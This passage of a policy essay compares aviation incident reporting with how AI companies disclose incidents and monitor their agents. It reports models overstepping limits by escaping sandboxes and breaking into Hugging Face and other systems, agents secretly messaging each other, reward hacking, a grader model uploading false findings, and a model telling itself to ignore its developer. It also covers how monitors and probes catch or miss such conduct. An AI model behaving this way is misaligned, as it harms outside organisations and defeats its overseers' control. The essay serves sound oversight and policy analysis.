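The inspector general also found that 147 of the 653 additional errors resulted only from a change in what counted as an error. A radar facility in Southern California had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal. The FAA's safety overseers withdrew the waiver in 2010 and reclassified landings made under it as errors.

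Without those landings, errors outside the high-altitude centres rose from 881 to 1,251, or 42 per cent, barely more than the 39 per cent at the centres. If candour had caused most of the increase, the count should have risen much more at the facilities that had depended on controllers' honesty. This comparison favours the inspector general's view but isn't decisive, because some changes could have raised the count everywhere. Reviewers had better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings, and the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's misheard instruction, a mistake that software measuring distances between aircraft can't detect.

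Serious cases provide a further check, as they do with injuries. The combined rate of high-risk and moderate-risk errors rose 36 per cent, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations, which also suggests that danger increased. But Mills notes that the FAA graded severity mainly from the controller's own account, and that controllers tended to play their errors down. Less fear of punishment could therefore have made the recorded errors look more serious as well as more numerous. Errors and reporting probably both increased, but nobody can now work out how much each contributed to the rise.

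### What each system missed

The effect of automatic detection is easier to see in 2012. On 30 January the FAA began using the software to count losses of separation near airports. In Mills's study, the monthly count averaged about 225 in the four months before the change and 437 in the eight months after. Busier summer traffic may account for some of the difference, but flying can't suddenly have become twice as dangerous. The old process had been missing a large share of these events, even though controllers had been promised protection from punishment for more than three years.

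Protected reporting brought in information that the FAA's official database lacked. In the 2011 fiscal year, controllers filed roughly 3,200 ATSAP reports about events that were already in the database and 5,300 about events that weren't, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012). Those 5,300 reports are the best evidence in the American case that protection brings problems to light, because most of the events would otherwise have stayed hidden.

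The figure of 5,300 is approximate. The committees that reviewed the reports didn't check these ones with the facilities concerned, because that could have exposed the controllers. The auditors estimated that supervisors already knew about roughly 6 per cent of them. Not every report described aircraft getting too close, so the total can't simply be added to the official error count.

The FAA also changed its performance measure. It replaced the error count, which had made better reporting look like more danger, with the number of high-risk losses of separation per 1,000 losses of all kinds, and set a target of 20. The rate was 24.5 in 2011 and 9.3 in 2012. But better reporting can lower this rate without any improvement in safety. If software finds twice as many minor losses, the rate roughly halves even if the number of dangerous ones stays the same.

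### What happened when protection failed

Denmark and the Netherlands show what can happen when reporters lose their protection. In 1997, a freedom of information law required the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), a presentation by the authority. The presentation mentions no new penalties, so fear of exposure alone may have stopped people from reporting.

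In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. FlightGlobal reports that Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, controllers' incident reports fell by half after the prosecution, according to Moxon, also writing for FlightGlobal. The head of Dutch air traffic control said the organisation was "still suffering because of it".

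Nobody counted how many incidents occurred in either country, so these falls don't directly measure the reporting rate. But each had a cause outside the reporting system, and there is no obvious reason why incidents themselves should have halved. The falls are probably better evidence than the rises that follow new reporting schemes, because those schemes often come with training, publicity and easier forms.

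Denmark's parliament restored protection in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory and gave pilots and controllers immunity for what they reported. Unusually, it also made revealing a report an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The law took effect that August, and a paper presented at a conference of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, described a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years. Because the law combined immunity with secrecy and a duty to report, the improvement doesn't show how much immunity achieved on its own.

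Looking more widely, Dekker and Laursen also found that systems that moved to confidential reporting all received far more reports. Organisations whose new system failed may have been less likely to publish the result, so there may be exceptions. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, drew the same conclusion, telling FlightGlobal that incident reporting had failed to improve because most countries did not protect reporters.

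### Do the extra reports prevent harm?

A report can prevent harm only if someone acts on it, and there is good evidence that people often do. An ATSAP report about a shortened runway at Chicago led the FAA to change how controllers across the country tell pilots about shortened runways. Other ATSAP reports helped resolve a long-standing problem with altitude readings in cold weather. NASA says its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

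NASA calls the number of accidents these changes prevented "unknowable", and aircraft, training and navigation all improved over the same half-century. Hospitals are a better place to look for an effect because researchers can review charts to count injuries that staff don't report, but Edmondson's study did not settle whether more open wards harm fewer patients.

Some reports also get little attention. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, the director of ASRS said its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports had reached record levels. About 10 part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but NASA fully processed only 20 per cent of them. The others could still prompt an alert, but nobody contacted the reporter or entered the account in the public database.

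Automatic detection can create an even larger backlog. In 2013 the inspector general found that the FAA had 16 people to investigate losses of separation, a job previously shared among at least 300. It expected the software to add 600 to 900 cases a day once all facilities' data came in. The FAA responded by concentrating on the closest encounters, which is sensible, but distance alone can be a poor guide to danger. Facility officials pointed out that two aircraft might avoid a collision only because of a cockpit alarm, yet stay far enough apart to fall outside the review.

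Confidentiality encourages controllers to report, but it makes the reports harder to use and can prevent people at the facility from fixing the problem. One facility manager who asked for ATSAP data about errors at his own site received a version without times or controllers' positions, and could do little with it. In January 2012, the FAA began testing a way to give five facilities more detailed information about themselves.

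### Who decides what was an honest mistake

A just culture depends on someone deciding which mistakes were honest, and reporters will care about who that is.

For pilots who report to NASA, the FAA decides whether they are protected from punishment, and they can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's article, describes a case in which a pilot lost the protection because the board agreed that the conduct was not deliberate but found that it was not inadvertent either. A pilot who has just made a mistake may struggle to tell whether it would count as inadvertent.

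A committee with one member each from air traffic management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office reviews each ATSAP report. All three must agree on the outcome, so controllers have a say through their union. This makes the promise of protection more believable, but it also lets any one member block a stricter response.

The inspector general thought the committees were too lenient. One accepted a report about a controller who watched a video player on duty, which the auditors considered misconduct. Another refused extra training for a controller who had caused a serious loss of separation between a small plane and a Boeing 737. It refused because the controller had no history of poor performance, although the controller had been certified in that position for only eight days. Committees assigned training in just 108 of about 8,500 cases in 2011. The auditors warned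 that ATSAP could come to look like an "amnesty program".

Protecting controllers from punishment doesn't have to prevent managers from correcting them. Managers could still discuss an event with a controller and offer coaching, but some wrongly believed that they couldn't once it had been reported. Committees were also reluctant to order training after events that managers didn't know about, since the training could reveal who had reported them. Without the promise of protection, the FAA might have had no report and no chance to train anyone. That argument is weaker where radar or a supervisor had already detected the error.

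When committees couldn't agree on what "gross negligence" meant, the FAA and the union added a second test of whether the controller "knowingly introduced an unacceptable level of risk". The inspector general doubted that this would settle the disagreements, because people can disagree just as much about what is unacceptable.

Having one agency learn from incidents and another hold people accountable avoids some of these disputes. Wei and Heim, who looked to other industries for lessons about AI, found that few systems manage to do both. They call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by an agency that doesn't regulate the industry. In American aviation, the FAA can still find reckless pilots through radar, inspections and complaints, while NASA collects accounts that pilots would be unlikely to give the FAA.

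## What do AI companies report about their own incidents, and what holds them back?

AI companies investigate their own incidents and largely decide what to publish. They test unreleased models on their own computers, where outside bodies have no equivalent of the radar that records a pilot's mistake. In 2026, several companies disclosed that models had broken out of such tests and into other organisations' systems. These disclosures are the best evidence so far of how the industry reports danger, though most come from OpenAI.

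The models were working as AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, often for hours without supervision. Companies usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to find the limits of their ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

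- 12 May: an agent left a message for other agents in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.
- Late May: an OpenAI team noticed such messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- 5 July: after the software store failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. It later rebuilt the store, which also wiped the messages, and resumed testing.
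- 11 July: agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it without knowing who was responsible.
- 19 and 20 July: another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI went public within a day of linking its models to the breach of Hugging Face's systems, but more than seven weeks after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

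Accounts of how OpenAI found out conflict. OpenAI (2026) first said that its own security team had discovered the activity. But the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California's attorney general filed against the company in November, says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both accounts the victim caught the intruders first.

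### Cases that took months to emerge

Other incidents went undisclosed for much longer. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that in early September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

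On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for publishing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's instructions or wishes. It released six cases that day, and by 16 October there were 19. Most had happened in May or June, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports. For some, the dates of the event, its discovery and its publication are all known, at least roughly:

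| Case | Happened | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Agent makes a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Two more of the four cases published that week | June | August or September | Mid-October |
| Model used to grade other models tries to upload false findings | 6 October | By mid-October | By 16 October |

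Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told their surroundings were a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models were also partly at fault because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported another case, which is not among the four.

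Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. One company's admission may make the next one less damaging, or prompt other companies to search their own records. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no such incidents. Within weeks, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

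### Noticing an incident and recognising it

After July, OpenAI went back through old records with better monitoring tools, and much of what it found dated from the spring and early summer. The run of disclosures in the autumn therefore does not mean that agents behaved worse then. More incidents were recorded because the company looked for them, as happened when the FAA's software uncovered air traffic errors.

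Failure to notice incidents also explains much of the delay in disclosing them. The cryptocurrency payment became public about 16 weeks after it happened. Even if OpenAI discovered it on September 1, nobody at the company had known about it for more than nine of those weeks. A stricter publication deadline would not have shortened that period.

In the Hugging Face case, though, staff had noticed the warning signs. The people who saw the messages in May did not handle the security incident in July. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents implied. They fixed the software store and restarted the tests that led to the intrusion. Information can be lost inside a company just as it can between a worker and a regulator.

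The way OpenAI classified such events also kept them from being reported as incidents. After its agents were found to have edited a wiki without authorisation, OpenAI said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", according to SiliconANGLE. It had described such behaviour in research publications, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion went through the ordinary process for security breaches. Similarly, hospital staff failed to record patient harm because they often did not think the reporting system was meant for it.

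These explanations come mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in people believing that it overlooked events rather than kept quiet about them. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and responded. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides very little evidence of why warnings led to no action.

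The attorney general alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, put growth before safety and refused to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure missing from the company's published cases.

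OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October and had counted more than 80 losses of control. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the company had also sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. These totals count different things, so dividing 19 by 80 does not give the share of incidents that OpenAI publishes. One escape can affect several organisations, and some published cases, such as models that invented missing data, involved no escape. Calculating the reporting rate would require a full list of incidents.

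### How OpenAI decides what to publish

Under OpenAI's new scheme, any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for publication. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. If the reviewers decide against publishing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

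OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers unexpected or concerning behaviour even when it causes no harm, so it includes near misses. Several of the first cases never left the company's own systems. In one, a model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developer, which outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering.

However, the slowest track covers the cases that matter most to outsiders. Publishing a security hole before anyone has repaired it invites further attacks, which is a good reason to withhold technical details from the public for a time, but not to delay telling the affected organisation. The scheme also leaves the final decision to senior leaders, who have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure.

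### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, requires a developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

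The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. FPF's *California’s SB 53*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists four kinds, which in simplified form are:

- tampering with a model that leads to serious harm;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or comparable harm;
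- a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", although it looks at first like the fourth kind. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to KQED, the law did not apply because the intrusion caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

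The second reason is debatable. The statute exempts deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would get around the company's own controls. A developer shouldn't have to report an escape attempt it deliberately provoked, but that is a poor reason to exempt an unexpected escape that damaged another company. Even if the exemption were read more narrowly, the state would have to find that the agents' deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

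SB 53 keeps reports confidential by exempting them from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Confidentiality protects companies from bad publicity but not necessarily from punishment, because the office or the attorney general can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

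Other governments have written similar rules:

| Scheme | Main deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office, or another authority for urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State authorities |
| OpenAI's voluntary scheme | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

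The New York figure comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines by the severity of the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries and property damage. Illinois has a framework modelled on California's, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). At the federal level, the US has relied on a nonbinding agreement between the White House and developers including OpenAI, who committed to more internal oversight and independent audits.

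Singer and colleagues describe the Californian approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The phrase for this, "trust but verify", comes from the state-commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). For incidents, the law has so far relied more on trust than on verification. ARI, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Under the law's reporting section, officials must review the reports they receive but have no power to look for missing ones, which supports ARI's criticism. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether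 anyone was complying.

Singer and colleagues also see the law as a first step, and want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. After July, that would require a definition that covers unauthorised entry into someone else's systems, whether or not it happened during a test.

### A proposed exchange for incidents and near misses

Some technology companies want an industry scheme that would cover such cases. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors but does not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

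According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an AI system that:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report certain near misses and preserve records of what the agent did, including its instructions and the credentials it used. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90.

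The draft avoids two problems with SB 53. The duty to report depends mainly on what the agent did, so nobody has to decide whether the harm was catastrophic. Incidents during tests are also not exempt, and a model's belief that its environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". Members would have had to report both the Hugging Face intrusion and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed.

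Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the alliance had modelled SAFE on NASA's aviation reporting system. He also compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. This combines confidential reports with recorder data, which aviation collects through separate programmes. AI companies need both, because an agent's log can show what the agent did but not why an engineer thought it was safe to continue the test.

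SAFE lacks the main incentive in NASA's scheme, protection from punishment. It has no formal safe harbour, so a company's report could be used as evidence against it. Members of the alliance hope that security firms' habit of sharing threat information will be enough to get companies to report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but it is much easier for a company to agree with a draft than to report its own break-in to a group that includes competitors.

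Anonymity would be harder too. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so NASA can remove names and still publish a useful account. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one had the accident. The draft would also invite government agencies to take part as observers without control. That could help the agencies learn from incidents, but a company that expects a lawsuit may prefer to exclude them.

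### The reporting condition for a company

The reporting condition applies to companies as well as workers, but the law adds little penalty for failing to report. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings notes, but SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company expects publishing an incident to cost it $40 million in legal fees, lost business and delays, net of any goodwill it earns. If the only penalty for silence were a $1 million fine, staying silent would be cheaper even if regulators were certain to catch it. Now suppose that exposure by someone else would also cost it $400 million in lost trust and larger lawsuits. Reporting is then cheaper if the chance of exposure is above roughly 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why outside discovery may matter more to a company than the fine.

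By this reasoning, companies would readily disclose break-ins that the victim has already noticed, but keep quiet about near misses inside their own systems. OpenAI's prompt announcement in July fits, since Hugging Face had already reported an attack publicly and to the police. OpenAI's later disclosures fit less well, because they included several cases that outsiders would probably never have found. But by then reporters and several state attorneys general were investigating, so the chance of exposure through a subpoena had risen, and OpenAI may have had more to gain from appearing open. It may also have wanted other developers to learn from its mistakes, as it said.

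Publicity about its incidents has brought OpenAI legal trouble, which lawyers at other companies will have noticed. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's first announcement, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. California served its own subpoena around the start of October and sued in November. In the complaint, California's attorney general cites later incidents, including some that OpenAI identified itself, as evidence of a continuing danger.

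But the lawsuit also makes silence riskier. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and withholding information from investigators. Companies will have a stronger reason to disclose incidents if the state wins mainly because OpenAI misled people, but they may conclude that it is safer not to count incidents if the state wins mainly because OpenAI had many of them.

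### Why incident counts can punish detection

Suppose that AI agents cause 100 serious incidents in a year at each of two companies. The first company reviews all of its agents' activity, catches 80 of the incidents and publishes every one. The second reviews a fifth of the activity, catches 16 and publishes half, so the public sees only eight. Ranking the companies by published incidents would make the second look ten times safer, although its agents are just as dangerous and it knows far less about what they do.

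The same distortion affects one company over time. OpenAI says it has extended its misalignment monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and all of its evaluations. It may therefore record more incidents even if its agents behave better. A board, investor or regulator that treated this increase as a failure would give the company a reason to monitor less carefully.

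California's annual totals will have this weakness, though anonymity will prevent rankings of companies. A rise in 2028 could mean that models became more dangerous, that companies started looking for incidents, or that lawyers settled on a broader reading of the definition. To distinguish between these, officials would need to know how much agent activity each company reviewed and how it found each incident.

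A fairer measure would be how many of the known break-ins a company found before an outsider did, and how long each took to find. By that measure, OpenAI did badly in July, when Hugging Face noticed first, and a company that reported no incidents would get no credit for that. The measure should cover only incidents that affected other organisations. Otherwise a company could improve its score by logging hundreds of trivial internal faults, much as the FAA's measure of serious losses of separation fell when more minor ones were found.

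### Why a duty to report is not enough

Voluntary disclosure has told the public a good deal in a few months, including about near misses that SB 53 leaves out. But nobody can tell what is missing. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and no official in Sacramento or Washington could answer. Hugging Face, Reuters and British government testers each revealed something from outside the companies. Without such outsiders, the record would contain only what companies had found and were willing to admit.

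A legal duty to report solves only part of this. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. A strict duty could discourage monitoring, because each new detector would create new reporting obligations. The American polluters who could disclose known violations without searching for others had a similar incentive not to look.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. One expert suspected that OpenAI made the request to burden smaller competitors. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have taken substantial engineering work, used a meaningful amount of computing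 power and delayed its research. A newer company might struggle to do the same.

The proposal has merit even if the suspicion is right. If every large developer has to monitor its agents, the one that monitors most closely will stand out less for finding problems. Lawmakers could limit the burden on small companies, as SB 53 already does by applying some duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

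Someone outside the company would still have to check. Cameras improved logbooks on Australian fishing boats when analysts compared a sample of the footage with what skippers had written. An auditor could similarly compare a random sample of agents' logs with a company's incident reports to estimate how many incidents the company had missed or left out. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading companies' safety practices, though not specifically of incident logs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, warning that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener now believes the bill would have covered the July intrusion.

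Mandatory reporting works best when the event is easy to define, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission. The victim of an intrusion also needs to know quickly. Near misses are harder to cover by law. Agents attempt forbidden actions far more often than they succeed, so a state office could receive more reports than it can read. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how to sort such information. A voluntary, confidential exchange seems better suited to near misses, with legal requirements reserved for actual intrusions and serious harm.

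### Protecting companies or protecting people

Immunity can help information move at two points. Protecting individuals helps it reach the company, and protecting companies helps it reach everyone else.

The case for protecting individuals is stronger. A misconfiguration connected Anthropic's tests to the internet, and whoever made a mistake like that is often best placed to explain it. The same is true of the staff who let OpenAI's test continue after the alert in June. If the first engineer to admit such a mistake loses their job, the next may fix the setting without reporting it. A company can promise not to punish honest mistakes even if no new law is passed. The promise takes little protection away from the public, because the company remains liable for the harm and still has strong reason to prevent it.

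Immunity would weaken an AI company's incentive to be careful more than it weakens an airline pilot's. A pilot who breaks a rule risks dying in a crash, but an AI company can profit from a hurried test while another organisation bears the damage. If reporting an incident removed the penalty, it could cost a company less to report than to build a better sandbox. Hugging Face and the Australian government should not lose their claims because OpenAI eventually admitted what happened.

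Corporate immunity is better suited to near misses that stay inside the company's own systems. These have no victim to compensate, outsiders are unlikely to discover them, and regulators could rarely have punished them. Promising not to use reports of them in enforcement would therefore weaken deterrence only slightly, and could bring in warnings that only the company can supply. For break-ins, which the victim may notice anyway, a reduced fine for prompt reporting would be enough, provided the company still paid for the damage and could not get the reduction repeatedly.

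The protection should also cover only the event reported. Some polluters who disclosed small violations later faced fewer inspections, and an AI company could likewise publish many minor faults to look candid while withholding a serious one. SB 53's reporting section offers no immunity of either kind. Its confidentiality would reassure a company worried about bad publicity much more than one worried about enforcement by the attorney general.

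## Does monitoring AI models reveal misbehaviour or teach them to hide it?

An AI company can watch its agents more closely than any employer can watch its staff. It can keep a full record of what an agent read, wrote and did, often including its visible reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers or acts. An agent has no job to lose, so the fear that keeps nurses and carpenters quiet need not apply. But developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and if a monitor's findings count towards the reward, training can favour misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise.

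### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to read the full record of each session, including the agent's inputs, actions and visible reasoning, and flag anything suspect. The monitor graded what it found by severity, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

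IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had by then run the system for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as scheming, the sustained pursuit of a hidden aim. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, set off moderate alerts, and many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own testers deliberately probing the system.

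The misbehaviour OpenAI found included attempts to upload files to the public internet. Agents were too ready to work around restrictions that kept them from finishing a user's task, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had any other aim.

OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups, where unusual behaviour may be more likely. Of 20 million sessions, 0.1 per cent is 20,000. A larger gap was that the system covered agents helping staff to write code, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test.

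OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. The system starts with activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside a model as it works instead of the text it writes. An AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and then people respond. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and describes probes that detect it in real time.

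Visible reasoning helps a monitor because a log of actions often doesn't show why an agent acted. The log might show that an agent edited a test file, while the reasoning shows that it did so because it couldn't fix the program. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In an earlier experiment, published in March 2025, OpenAI gave an agent unfinished programs and told it to make all their tests pass. During training, the agent discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all of its training tasks. A monitor that read both the agent's reasoning and its actions was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat the tests.

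### Are staff reports now redundant?

OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief UK, and it also found cases that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The employees' reports were still useful, because without them OpenAI could not have checked its monitor in this way.

Two independent sources can do more than confirm each other, because the overlap between them gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose that a monitor flags 200 events, staff report 20, and 15 events are on both lists. The lists then contain 205 different events. The monitor caught 15 of the 20 events that staff noticed, or 75 per cent. If it catches 75 per cent of all events, its 200 flags imply a total of about 267:

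estimated total = flagged by the monitor × reported by staff ÷ on both lists = 200 × 20 ÷ 15 ≈ 267

About 62 events would then be on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Events on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
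|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0 |
| 18 | 222 | 20 |
| 15 | 267 | 62 |
| 10 | 400 | 190 |

OpenAI's result corresponds to the top row, since the monitor had flagged everything that staff reported. How reassuring this is depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, the monitor could still be missing up to 14 per cent of events like those reported, at 95 per cent confidence. If there were only five, it could be missing up to 45 per cent.

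The estimate is too low if staff and the monitor notice the same conspicuous events. Both will probably notice an agent that deletes someone's files, but both may miss one that invents a single figure in a long report. If 300 events of the second kind happened in addition to the 267 and appeared on neither list, the calculation would still give 267, although the true total would be 567.

Staff can also make the estimate too high if they trust the monitor and stop reporting what they expect it to catch. In the example, they might leave out 12 of the 15 events that the monitor also flagged but still report the five it missed. The estimate would then double to 200 × 8 ÷ 3, or about 533, even though the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. If staff stop reporting altogether, there is no overlap from which to calculate an estimate. The company still has the monitor's 200 flags, but it has lost its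 evidence of what the monitor misses.

A random audit avoids the bias towards conspicuous events if the auditors recognise misbehaviour when they read it. OpenAI audits current internal traffic as one of its checks on the system. Random audits work poorly for rare events, though. If 20 million sessions contained 62 unseen events, an audit of 10,000 random sessions would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. But an employee who notices a strange result can go straight to the session that produced it.

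Several AI monitors give less protection than the same number of fully independent checks would. OpenAI's monitoring staff have said that they run several monitors on each session, including older models, which makes it less likely that a single fault will cause them all to miss the same misbehaviour. But models with similar training may share blind spots, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between a monitor and a person.

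Users are another source of evidence about misbehaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to infer from users' responses when a model has done something wrong. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Users can also find faults without seeing the model's reasoning, as when they complain that a program doesn't run.

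Using a model at work can also expose problems before anyone has built a monitor for them. When OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, it saw failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs of work before restoring access. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described monitoring as one of three measures, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and said that each has limits.

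However, staff don't always pass on what they see. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May decided not to intervene, stop work or tell anyone more senior. An automatic alert to people outside the team would not have depended on the team's decision. Monitors are therefore useful even for events that staff have already noticed, and staff are still useful for checking the monitors.

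### Watching a model and training it

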